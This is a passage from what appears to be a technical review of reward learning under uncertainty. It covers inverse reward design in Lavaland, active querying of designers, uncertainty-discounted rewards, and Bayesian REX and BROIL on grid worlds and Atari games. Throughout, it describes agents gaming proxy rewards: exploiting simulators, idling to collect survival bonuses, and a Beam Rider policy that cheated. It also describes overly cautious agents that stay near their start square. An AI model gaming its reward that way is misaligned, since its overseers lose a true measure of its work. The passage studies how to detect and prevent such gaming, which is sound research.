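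Suppose the training map offers two routes to the target, one across six squares of dirt and the other across four squares of grass. Alice could have written only two proxies, one leading to each route, and she wrote the one that leads over the dirt. Under candidate A, the agent loses 1 point per square of dirt and 3 per square of grass, so the dirt route scores −6 and the grass route −12. Under candidate B, it loses 1 point per square of either, so the routes score −6 and −4. The dirt route scores −6 under both candidates, so the numerator is the same and only the normalising constant differs. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability that Alice would write this proxy is $e^{-3}/(e^{-3}+e^{-6})$, or 0.95, under A and $e^{-3}/(e^{-3}+e^{-2})$, or 0.27, under B. If the candidates were equally likely beforehand, A now has a probability of 0.78.

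If lava is added to the list of features, its count is zero in every term, because no route on the training map touches any. Its weight therefore affects neither the numerator nor the constant, and versions of candidate A in which that weight is −100, 0 or 100 make Alice's choice equally likely. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the weight of lava is the same as its prior. The robot will then be wary of lava only if whoever chose that prior allowed for a heavy penalty.

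The constant is expensive to calculate, because each term means solving the planning problem for another proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One draws $N$ random proxies $w_i$, finds the feature counts $\phi_i$ that each produces, and adds the counts $\phi_w$ that the candidate $w$ itself would produce:

$$\hat Z(w) = e^{\beta w^\top\phi_w} + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} e^{\beta w^\top\phi_i}$$

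They found that including the candidate's own term helped. This term adds the best behaviour under $w$ to the alternatives, so a candidate can't look good merely because the random sample missed the routes it rewards most.

The other shortcut replaces alternative proxies with alternative routes $\xi$:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int e^{w^\top\phi(\xi)}\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would have behaved on the training map under the proxy, treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infers a reward from the demonstrations. The more reliable it assumes Alice is as a designer, the larger $\beta$ is.

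### Defining the worst case

If the prior makes lava as likely to be good as bad, a robot that maximises the average return will still walk across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of weight vectors $w_i$ from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. They compare two definitions of the worst, one for a whole route and one for each state $s_t$ along it:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\,\sum_{s_t\in\xi}\min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(s_t)$$

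Suppose a route crosses one square of lava and one of ice, both unfamiliar to the robot. The robot has drawn two samples of the reward function. In one, lava is worth −10 and ice +10, and in the other the values are swapped. The route totals 0 under both samples, so a planner that picks one worst sample for the whole route does not penalize it. A planner that picks the worst sample separately at each step scores the route at −20 and avoids it.

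In their comparison, choosing the worst case at each step was substantially more robust. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited sample from the posterior. The whole-route rule works only if a single sample contains the worst value of every kind of square, whereas the per-step rule can take the worst value of each kind from a different sample. If lava and ice are each worth +10 or −10 with equal probability, there is a 24% chance that none of five samples makes both of them bad, but only a 6% chance that the per-step rule lacks a bad value for at least one of them. The per-step rule gets this robustness by being more pessimistic than any single sample, since the route is worth 0 under both samples in the example.

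Worst-case planning also depends on which option counts as zero reward, so someone has to choose a reference point. Suppose one candidate reward function gives going ahead 4 points more than staying put, and another gives it 1 point less. If staying counts as zero, the worst case is 0 for staying and −1 for going, so the robot stays. If going counts as zero, the worst case is −4 for staying and 0 for going, so the robot goes, even though the difference between the two options is the same as before under each candidate. A planner that maximises the average reward would make the same choice both times. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a feature doesn't change their posterior.

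They tried three options. When they fixed the value of the starting state at zero, the robot tended to stay there when it was very unsure. When they used the average feature counts from the training map, it tried to reproduce the mix of terrain it would have met in training. The third option subtracted, for each candidate, the logarithm of the integral in $Z(w)$, so that a route scores well if it compares well with the other available routes. The training counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the training and test maps being similar, which meant the robot could usually find a route much like the ones it knew. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

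### Lavaland

Their test world, Lavaland, is a grid on which the robot moves in four directions. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps keep the same mix but replace 5% of the terrain with lava, which leaves 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted the share of runs in which the robot entered any lava. They compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that inferred a posterior, using either of the two shortcuts, and planned for the worst case. The four conditions differ in what the robot can sense:

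| Condition | What the robot senses | How lava appears to it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | As a feature that never occurred in training |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agreed in training | As grass to one sensor and the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each square | As numbers unlike those for the other terrains |
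| Classifier features | The output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target | As one of the three familiar terrains |

In the conditions with 50-number observations, Alice has no indicator for lava and has forgotten that it might exist. She intends rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For the raw-observation condition, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples of the three terrains and fitted a linear formula that predicts these rewards from the 50 numbers. The formula gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that takes the formula literally may well enter the lava.

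The paper plots the shares of runs as bars without printing the figures, so readers can compare the conditions only roughly. With inference and worst-case planning, the robot entered lava less often in the side-effect condition and stepped on the deceptive squares less often in the reward-hacking condition. The raw-observation results were much the same. Many weightings of the 50 numbers would have produced the same behaviour in training, and some of them penalise lava, so the worst-case planner avoided it.

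Every robot did much worse with classifier features. The literal robot did worse because the classifier labels each square before the reward formula scores it, and with many lava squares there is a good chance it labels at least one as the target. Inference was also harder because the robot had to work out Alice's wishes by fitting a linear reward to behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are a non-linear transformation of the 50 numbers.

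Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the planner by comparing versions of it on the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions before running the full experiment. The results for those two conditions therefore make the planner look somewhat better than it is, and the raw-observation condition is the fairer test. The experiment varied whether the robot took the proxy literally and which shortcut it used, but it didn't include a robot that inferred the posterior and then planned for the average. The results therefore show the combined effect of inference and caution, but not how much each contributed.

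The researchers also didn't measure how much the caution hurt the robot's performance. The share of runs that enter lava doesn't depend on how long the detour was or whether the robot reached the target, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. They acknowledge that their planner avoids unknown good things as well as bad ones, even a giant pot of gold. They also expect the method to fail if the prior contains nothing close to the true reward. For instance, if the robot sensed terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no linear formula would capture what Alice wants. Their model of her mistakes treats errors as independent and leaves out systematic bias. No human designer took part in the study.

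### Asking the designer

They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would solve the pot-of-gold problem. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, worked out what such questions could look like. Their example is a flight-booking agent whose reward Alice adjusts until it picks the $7 non-stop flight she wants. The agent learns from the finished reward which flight was best in training, but nothing about overnight flights, because she never had to weigh one against the price. So it offers her two rewards, one that would lead it to book a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to book an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but by choosing the $8 one she shows that she would pay to avoid flying at night.

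Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers, on a choice among 100 flights and on a 10-by-10 grid. After as few as five questions, agents that asked the designer to choose from small sets of rewards did better in new environments than agents that offered the full range. The agents interpreted the answers using the same formula and error rate that the simulated designer used to produce them, so the experiments didn't test how the agents would handle people who err in other ways. When the agent wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident and still performed badly. Mindermann and colleagues also concede that questions about a training map without lava can't reveal what the designer thinks of lava.

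In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) therefore asked the questions about successive batches of new maps and had the agent plan cautiously in the meantime. On 12-by-12 grids, the agent found the true reward after 10 to 30 updates of its posterior. When all the questions concerned a single map, it came close after about 50 updates but never found the true reward exactly. In a version where each batch introduced new features, cautious planning nearly halved the variance of the agent's reward while the agent was still very unsure.

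While the agent was unsure of the reward, the cautious planner took routes with a much smaller true reward than a planner that simply maximised the average. Its losses disappeared only once the agent had almost settled on the right reward, and by then the other planner was performing optimally too. On average, the caution lost more reward than it saved. In some cases the agent stayed close to its starting square, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success". Liampas adds that a strong enough penalty on uncertainty could make an agent prefer an action it knows to be harmful to a good one it is unsure about.

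Another option is for the robot to choose the situations the designer looks at. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, tried this with a simulated car that must merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance from other vehicles. After each version of the reward, the robot updates its posterior and proposes the traffic situation where it expects the designer's next revision to be most informative. The situations it proposed often looked easy. One was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the current reward led to a crash.

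Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's institution then designed rewards over four rounds. They worked with the robot's proposals, with random situations, and with situations ranked as difficult because other vehicles and cones were close. He and Dragan tested the resulting rewards in new situations by counting seven kinds of violation, including collisions and driving off the road. The robot's proposals led to the fewest violations. In some of the proposals that the experts rated as most problematic, the car narrowly missed another vehicle but violated none of the criteria, so a designer who searched only for violations would have overlooked them.

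This is Grade 2 evidence, with real designers and a harmless task. The benefit came from using uncertainty to decide what to ask before the car drove anywhere, so the car did not have to drive timidly. But the robot can only propose situations that its simulator can produce. He and Dragan warn that if the roads the car ends up on are drastically different, it may still fail in ways that nobody anticipated. *CRED* (2026) applies a similar idea to preference-based learning, searching for environments in which a person's choice between routes would be most informative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the written proxy. Its method assumes that the proxy errs by giving too much reward, but it still did better than other repair methods in a grid world where that assumption was false.

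### Discounting uncertain rewards

An agent can also keep the proxy unchanged and give less weight to rewards it is unsure about. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports that this reduced visits to hidden traps by 93.6%. The agent crosses a grid towards a goal worth +10 and loses 0.1 for each step. On a trap square, the agent observes a reward of +4, but the true reward is a penalty. The agent can return to the trap repeatedly, so an ordinary learner soon spends most of its time doing that.

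Singha's agent uses an ensemble of five estimates of the value of each action, and also receives reward ratings from three simulated annotators. It then chooses the action with the highest score:

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1+\lambda\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the five estimates, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. In the main tests $\lambda$ is 2 and both weights are 0.5, so the denominator is $1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h$. An action with a mean value of 4 and $\sigma_m+\sigma_h=1$ scores 2, so it ranks below an action with a mean value of 3 and no uncertainty, which scores 3.

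To find out which parts matter, Singha removed them one at a time on a 6-by-6 grid with one trap:

| Source of uncertainty | Discounting | Trap visits |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 16.2 |
| Five estimates | No | 14.8 |
| Five estimates and annotators | No | 13.5 |
| Annotators | Yes | 9 |
| Five estimates | Yes | 4 |
| Five estimates and annotators | Yes | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty without acting on it made little difference, so the discounting is responsible for most of the reduction. This tests cause more directly than the Lavaland experiment does. However, the annotators' contribution is partly built into the experiment. According to the appendix, the third annotator's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else, while the other two are equally noisy on all squares. The typical disagreement among the three is therefore about 0.61 at a trap and 0.22 elsewhere,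 which effectively marks the traps for the agent. All three annotators' ratings are also centred on the true reward, so an agent could have learned that the trap was bad by averaging them, but Singha's comparisons don't include such an agent.

The agent that used only its own five estimates is better evidence, because it had no such marks and still reduced its visits to 4. But the table doesn't show whether it avoided the trap because the estimates differed there in particular, or because discounting made it pursue high values less in general. Singha could have tested this by shuffling the uncertainties among the squares and running the agent again.

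It is also doubtful that the full agent reached the goal. Its true return on the 6-by-6 grid was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for ordinary Q-learning. An episode lasts at most 40 steps at −0.1 each, so never reaching the goal scores exactly −4.0. Walking directly to the goal in the far corner takes ten steps and would earn about 9. An agent that paced between the first two squares for the whole episode would also visit no traps and score −4.0.

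Singha says the agent converged on the goal around episode 400, and its observed return of 9.1 would fit a direct walk there. But an agent that visits no traps should have the same observed and true returns, unless the two rewards differ somewhere else, and this agent's true return was −4.0. Singha gives the gap as 3.2, although 9.1 and −4.0 differ by 13.1. On the 10-by-10 grid the agent's mean reward was 1.23, again well below the roughly 8 for a direct walk. Singha says the reward was low because the agent successfully avoided the traps, but an agent can avoid the traps and still collect the +10.

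The trap counts are also inconsistent. For the last 100 episodes on the 10-by-10 grid, one table gives 10 visits for Singha's agent and 141 for the baseline, while another gives 274 and 4,289.5. The baselines may differ, since the larger figure is for a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning, but that can't explain the two figures for Singha's agent. The reduction is similar in both tables, at 92.9% and 93.6%. But the agent enters a trap on average once in ten episodes according to the first table and nearly three times per episode according to the second, a difference that would matter a good deal if the traps were real.

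### When the formula reverses

The score has a further problem when values are negative. Dividing a negative number by something larger than 1 brings it closer to zero, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. With $\lambda = 4$ and a combined, weighted uncertainty of 1, an action with a mean of −10 scores −2 and beats a certain loss of 3. Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the mean, which is the usual alternative, doesn't have this effect:

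| Action | Mean | Uncertainty | Score $J$, $\lambda=4$ | Mean minus 4 × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain small loss | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Uncertain large loss | −10 | 1 | −2 | −14 |
| Small loss, with 20 added | 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Large loss, with 20 added | 10 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Singha proves that the score falls as uncertainty rises, but only for actions with a positive mean. Adding a constant large enough to make every value positive avoids the reversal, as the lower half of the table shows, but the size of the constant affects how cautious the agent is. For example, an uncertain action with a mean of 20 scores 4 and beats an action with a certain value of 3. If we add 10 to both means, the uncertain action scores 6 and loses to 13. Like the worst-case planner in Lavaland, the agent needs a reference point, and the formula implicitly uses zero.

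The formula suits the traps because their observed reward is positive. It would not suit many real hazards, where an agent often has some evidence that an action is harmful but is unsure how harmful. Even at a trap, the score never changes sign, so an action with a positive mean outranks every action with a negative mean, however uncertain the positive estimate is and however large $\lambda$ is. Discounting can make the agent prefer the goal to the trap, but it can't make the agent prefer a step with negative value to the trap. It is therefore hard to see how the formula could produce an agent that avoids the trap and never reaches the goal.

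Singha rejects subtraction because the result can become negative and destabilise learning. Singha also offers a proof that learning converges when each reward is multiplied by a fixed reliability weight. However, the agent chooses actions by dividing its estimates of total value by an uncertainty that changes as it learns, so the proof covers a simpler rule than the one the agent uses.

Singha also tested the method on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. Walker2d has no trap square, so Singha checked for reward hacking by comparing returns with 110, used as the reference for stable walking. Singha based this figure on a separate policy, which was trained with a penalty on jerky joint movements and averaged 108.3. Standard agents reached returns of about 350, which Singha interprets as exploitation of flaws in the physics simulation. The discounting agent stayed near 110, which Singha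 counts as success.

A return far above the reference could come from exploiting the simulator or from walking faster. A penalty on joint movement would also limit the score of an agent that walks without such exploits. An agent could stay near 110 because it detected the exploits or because discounting made it a weaker learner. Singha mentions inspecting by hand the gaits of policies that scored above the reference, but doesn't report how many were faulty. That count, ideally made by people who didn't know which agent they were watching, would be much better evidence than the returns.

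### Hazards in convenient places

Singha explicitly assumes that, on average, the error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the two uncertainties. Where that is true, discounting uncertain rewards is sensible. The trap experiment can't test the assumption, because Singha put the annotators' disagreement on the same squares as the traps. Lavaland has the same limitation, because lava is the only terrain missing from the training map, so the posterior is widest on the lava.

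Adding harmless unfamiliar terrain, such as clover, would show how much an agent loses by being cautious. Suppose an agent loses 2 points by taking a detour and 100 by crossing a harmful square. In Lavaland all unfamiliar terrain is harmful, so the detour is always better. If one unfamiliar square in 20 were harmful, crossing would lose 5 points on average and the detour would still be better. If one in 100 were harmful, crossing would lose only 1 point on average, but a worst-case planner would still take the detour every time. How often unfamiliar things are dangerous depends on where the robot works, and neither experiment estimates it.

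A fair test would also include danger that looks familiar, such as a dirt path that has iced over. The classifier condition in Lavaland comes closest, because the classifier can give only familiar labels and may present lava to the robot as the target. All the methods did much worse there. The equivalent in Singha's grid would be three annotators who all give the trap the same high rating. Their disagreement would be zero, and the agent would have only its own five estimates. Singha reports that the spread of those estimates tends to shrink as the agent becomes familiar with a square, and credits the annotators' persistent disagreement with keeping the agent away from the trap. Singha also notes that biases and fatigue often affect real human feedback, and people who share a bias will tend to agree.

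## Atari games: detecting a policy that cheats, and rejecting one that plays well

In the grid worlds, at most a few dozen numbers described each square. An agent that plays an Atari game sees only the screen, so it has to learn which features of the picture matter before it can estimate how uncertain it is about the worth of each. Bayesian REX (Bayesian Reward Extrapolation), the fast inference method of Brown and colleagues, does both. They used the resulting posterior mainly to inspect finished policies, by calculating how badly each might do under the rewards that fit the data.

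### Scoring a policy under thousands of rewards

For each game, Brown and colleagues started with 12 recordings of a program playing at different stages of its training. They ranked the recordings by true score, so the resulting 66 pairs contain none of the mistakes that people would make. They also hid the score and number of lives shown on the screen.

The method first trains a neural network to compress four successive frames into 64 numbers, the features $\phi(s)$. The network is trained at the same time to predict which recording ranks higher, which action the player took between two frames, what comes next and how far apart in time two frames are, and to reconstruct the original frames. Each task requires the features to keep different information. For example, the player's movement is enough to identify the action, but not to predict what happens next.

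The program then freezes the network and defines the reward as a weighted sum of the network's features, $R(s) = w^\top\phi(s)$. Only the 64 weights in $w$ are still uncertain. If $\Phi_\tau$ is the sum of the features over all frames of recording $\tau$, the recording's total reward is $w^\top\Phi_\tau$. The program can calculate $\Phi_\tau$ once for each of the 12 recordings and store it.

To sample the weights, Bayesian REX uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each candidate in proportion to its probability. The program takes a small random step from the current weights, rescales the result to length 1, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate how well the new weights explain the 66 rankings. If the new weights have a higher posterior probability than the old ones, the program moves to them. If their probability is, for example, a third as high, it moves with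 probability one third and otherwise stays at the old weights. Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps for each game and discarded the first 5,000, which still depend on the starting point.

Each step takes only a few multiplications with the stored sums. Classical Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have to train a new Atari player for every candidate reward, and training each player takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor. Bayesian REX draws 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop, which at that rate would take the classical method over a century.

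The linear reward also makes it quick to evaluate a policy. Brown and colleagues ran each policy 100 times, averaged the summed features to get $\Phi_\pi$, and multiplied it by each sampled $w$. This gives the policy's return under each plausible reward. The 5th percentile of these returns is the policy's VaR, which they call a high-confidence lower bound. If the posterior is right, the true return is above the bound with probability 0.95. The returns are in arbitrary units, so they are useful only for comparing policies.

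The speed depends on freezing the network. If the 64 features leave out something that people care about, no choice of $w$ can put it back, and the bound doesn't reflect it. Brown and colleagues' bounds depend on good features, a random walk that explores quickly, and accurate rankings. They leave detecting missing relevant features to later work.

### A policy that does nothing

Better players usually survive longer, so the learned reward may include a small bonus for every frame. Brown and colleagues tested this with a policy that never presses a button. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, this policy survives until the emulator times out, with a score of 0. They compared it with A to D, four snapshots of an agent in training on the true score:

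| Beam Rider policy | True score | Steps | Predicted mean | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480.6 | 1,373 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| B | 703.4 | 1,413 | 22.7 | 11.9 |
| C | 1,828.5 | 2,390 | 45.5 | 24.9 |
| D | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |

Anyone who chose by the predicted mean would pick the idle policy. The bound reveals the problem because the policy idles for nearly 100,000 frames, so even slight uncertainty about the reward for each idle frame adds up to large uncertainty about the total.

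In this game, dividing the predicted mean by the number of steps would also have identified the idle policy, without any measure of uncertainty. The idle policy's predicted mean is about 0.001 per step, a twelfth of policy A's. But this simpler check fails in Seaquest, a submarine game, where idling has a predicted mean of about 0.025 per step, the same as the two best snapshots.

The bound fails in Seaquest too. It gives the idle policy 842.5 and the best of the four snapshots about 25. The plausible reward functions all score idling highly, so their scores don't vary enough to lower the bound. Brown and colleagues reduced the idle policy's bound to −578.2 by adding one recording of idle play and ranking it last, but they had to suspect the problem first.

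One of the researchers also played some games badly on purpose. In Beam Rider, the bounds correctly ranked good play highest, followed by bad play, pretending to play, and steering into enemy fire. In Space Invaders, hiding behind a barrier without shooting had a higher bound (39.0) than shooting only some of the aliens (25.9), even though hiding scored 0 and shooting scored 315. Hiding had lasted longer. When only the first 600 steps were counted, hiding ranked below the three highest-scoring styles.

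In Beam Rider, an earlier version of the method had itself produced a policy that cheated by flicking left and right to stay between the enemies' lines of fire. It scored 2.2 over 2,000 steps and had the lowest bound of the three policies compared, 10.2. But of the other two, the policy that scored 649 had a higher bound (38.1) than the one that scored 2,135 (19.5).

*Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) describes this work as the first practical approach to detecting reward hacking automatically. The calculation is automatic, but the Seaquest result shows that it can miss even an extreme case.

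### The best player in Breakout

In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out layers of bricks. Brown and colleagues compared the snapshots and an idle policy with a policy trained on the single most probable reward in the posterior:

| Breakout policy | True score | Mean | 5th percentile | Mean, two rankings added | 5th percentile, two rankings added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
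| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

With the original rankings, the policy that plays best has by far the lowest bound, well below that of a policy that never releases the ball. An operator who chose by the bound would pick policy D and get a score of about 41 instead of 401.

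This is probably because the best demonstration scored only 32. None of the 12 recordings shows a player reaching the top layers, so the rankings can't rule out a reward that favours clearing only the lower bricks. The strong policy is unfamiliar because it plays much better than any demonstration, and the bound doesn't distinguish this from unfamiliar bad behaviour.

Brown and colleagues repaired this by adding one recording of the strong policy, ranked above the original 12, and one of the idle policy, ranked below them. The strong policy's bound rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. Two recordings can add up to 25 pairs to the original 66, so this uses a person's time efficiently. However, they tested the repaired posterior only on the two policies they had just ranked, so it is unclear whether it would recognise a strong player with a different style or another way of stalling.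 The repair also needs a judge who can recognise play that is far better than any in the demonstrations.

The results for all five games show how often the bound changes the choice of policy, and whether the change is for the better:

| Game | True score of the policy with the highest mean | True score of the policy with the highest bound |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 0 | 2,586.7 |
| Breakout | 401.0 | 41.2 |
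| Enduro | 496.7 | 496.7 |
| Seaquest | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,143.7 | 1,143.7 |

The bound helped in Beam Rider, hurt in Breakout, and made no difference in the other three. In Enduro and Space Invaders, both the bound and the mean ranked all seven policies correctly, including some that played much better than the demonstrations. The comparisons for Beam Rider and Seaquest included only the snapshots and the idle policy.

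The outcome also depends on the features. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, used the same 12 demonstrations per game but trained the features on the rankings alone. In Breakout, the bound was correctly higher for the policy trained on the most probable reward (75.7) than for doing nothing (−134.9). But in Enduro, a racing game, the best player had the lowest bound. In Beam Rider, a policy that scored 878.7 had the highest bound, well above that of a policy that scored 2,618.5. Brown and Niekum suspected that their features fitted the rankings too closely. A user without access to the true score could not have told which set of features to trust in which game.

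Other ways of estimating the uncertainty had different faults. An ensemble of five networks never gave the idle policy the highest bound, even in Seaquest, but in Breakout it gave the highest bound to policy A, which scored about 2. Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of one network, gave the idle policy the highest bound in both Breakout and Seaquest.

None of the policies in these comparisons was trained to avoid risk. Brown and colleagues trained them on the true score, the posterior mean, or the most probable reward. The results therefore show how well a posterior reveals risk in a finished policy, but the paper leaves to future work whether an agent that plans with the posterior would behave more safely.

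### Mixing the average with the worst cases

BROIL (Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning), which Brown and colleagues published later in 2020, plans with the whole posterior. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

where $\psi(\pi,R)$ measures how well the policy does under reward $R$. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent cares only about the average over the posterior, and at $\lambda = 0$ only about the worst cases, so a smaller $\lambda$ means more caution. As before, $\alpha = 0.95$ means the worst 5%.

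In the delivery robot example from the first section, the mixing weight $\lambda$ determines which route the robot takes if it can't ask. The shortcut has a mean of −8.6 and a CVaR of −27, so its mixed score is $-8.6\lambda - 27(1-\lambda)$. The detour scores −10 for any $\lambda$, so the robot takes the shortcut only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.92.

The user also chooses $\psi$, which can be the policy's return or that return minus what the demonstrator would have earned under the same reward. With the second choice, anything the agent does exactly as often as the demonstrator cancels out, so only departures from the demonstration carry risk. This sets the demonstrator's return as zero, and the choice of what counts as zero also affected the planner in Lavaland.

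Brown and colleagues compared the two versions on a small grid of red and white squares. The agent saw a single demonstration that stayed on white squares, so it didn't know how bad red was. When $\psi$ was the return, the agent took a shortcut across a red square even at $\lambda = 0$, the most cautious setting, because each extra step on white probably had a cost too. When $\psi$ was the margin over the demonstrator, the agent avoided red completely at $\lambda = 0$ and became more willing to cross it as $\lambda$ rose.

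In another test, a factory could replace the parts of an ageing machine at a fairly predictable cost or leave them alone, which was cheaper on average but could be ruinous. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent never replaced the parts. At $\lambda = 0$ it always replaced them when the machine was in its oldest state, and sometimes earlier. Brown and colleagues report a large gain in CVaR for a small loss of average return, but they show the trade-off only as a curve.

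Brown and colleagues scored the policies in both tests against the same posterior distribution over rewards that the agent had used for planning. The tests therefore show how much average return an agent gives up for better returns in the worst cases if its posterior is right, but not what happens if it is wrong. They state that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety and that its policies may not match people's intuitions about safe behaviour.

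BROIL finds the policy by linear programming, which took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 squares. But it needs a full list of the states and the probability of every move between them, which rules out Atari games and most robots.

### Learning to be cautious by trial and error

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* removes that restriction. Its method, PG-BROIL, improves a neural-network policy by trial and error. In each round, the agent runs its current policy and scores the same episodes under every sampled reward $r_i$. It works out which rewards make up the worst tail, and then adjusts the policy to do better, giving each reward the weight

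$$P(r_i)\left(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i \le \sigma^*]\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is the policy's average return under $r_i$, $\sigma^*$ is the edge of the tail, and the bracketed term is 1 inside the tail and 0 outside it. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, a reward inside the tail has six times the influence of an equally probable one outside it. As the policy improves under the rewards in the tail, others may replace them. These calculations require no additional episodes.

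The researchers first gave the agent a ready-made distribution of rewards. In one task, a simulated robot could reach its goal directly through a grey region that was worth +5 on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. With a high $\lambda$ the robot drove straight through, at $\lambda = 0.45$ it partly avoided the region, and with a low $\lambda$ it took a longer path around almost all of it. The average return fell as the agent became more cautious, but the paper again shows this only as curves. At $\lambda = 0$ the policy was worse than at $\lambda = 0.2$ on both average return and CVaR. The researchers attribute this to unstable training when the agent optimizes only the tail. A smoother measure of risk gave similar results.

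They then used Bayesian REX to infer the posterior from a few ranked demonstrations. One agent maximised the posterior mean and the other used PG-BROIL:

| Task | Measure | Posterior mean | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | Pieces of trash collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot | Steps in the forbidden grey region | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Reacher | Steps in the uncertain region | 13.5 | 1.7 |
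| Atari Boxing | Hits scored minus hits taken | 1.6 | 23.9 |

The two agents inferred the reward in the same way but used the posterior differently, a comparison missing from the Lavaland experiment. Caution improved every measure without visibly lowering average performance.

The Reacher task, in which a simulated arm moves to a target, is the closest to Lavaland. The demonstrations never entered the uncertain region, but in testing it sometimes lay between the arm and the target. The sampled rewards for the region ranged from −1 to +1 and happened to have a positive average, so the agent that used the mean often went in, while PG-BROIL mostly stayed out. In Boxing, the posterior mean gave a high value to landing punches and little weight to the danger of being hit. PG-BROIL learned to defend itself because it had to do well under other rewards too.

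The TrashBot result is harder to interpret. One of the researchers steered a simulated robot through three pairs of demonstrations, in which it collected trash and avoided a grey border. The robot also spent most of its time in the white area, so a learner might conclude that being there was the goal. PG-BROIL allowed for rewards under which the white area was bad, so staying there was not a safe way to score. But another agent, trained on a single best estimate of the reward that heavily emphasized trash, still collected only 2.6 pieces. The researchers suspect that its training got stuck on the small, steady reward for staying in the white area. Some of PG-BROIL's advantage may therefore come from a reward that is easier to learn from, and not from avoiding risk.

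The figures also overstate PG-BROIL's performance somewhat. For TrashBot and Boxing, the researchers report results for the best value of $\lambda$ they tried (0.8 and 0.3), which nobody could identify without knowing the true reward. An appendix gives a different TrashBot result after the same amount of training, in which PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 steps in the grey region, more than the agent that used the mean. In Reacher, the number of steps at the target varied so much between episodes that the difference there means little. The researchers also reduced the posterior to only 20 sampled rewards, so the worst 5% in TrashBot was a single reward function.

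These results look much better than those of Bajgar and colleagues, whose cautious policies lost more average return than they gained in CVaR. The difference is probably due to the tasks. A cautious policy loses little where the average reward is misleading and a safe alternative does almost as well, and the researchers designed TrashBot and Reacher to be ambiguous in this way.

PG-BROIL also had an easier problem than Bayesian REX, because the researchers supplied two or three hand-made features, such as whether the boxer had just been hit. They leave learning from raw pixels to future work, and the Breakout bounds suggest how that might go wrong. Under the original posterior, a very cautious agent would do worse on its own objective by clearing the upper bricks, so it would probably learn to play about as well as policy D.

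### Faster posteriors, used for asking questions

More recent work has made posteriors over neural-network rewards cheaper to compute, mostly in order to ask people fewer questions. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, don't freeze all but the last layer, as Bayesian REX does. They let the whole network vary, but only in a few directions:

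$$\theta = Az + \theta_*$$

Here $\theta$ contains all the network's weights, $\theta_*$ is a starting point from ordinary training, $A$ is a fixed matrix, and the short vector $z$ is the only uncertain quantity. After each answer, the mean and covariance of $z$ are updated by an extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The full covariance matrix for a network with 10,000 weights would have 100 million entries, while the covariance matrix for a 100-dimensional $z$ has 10,000.

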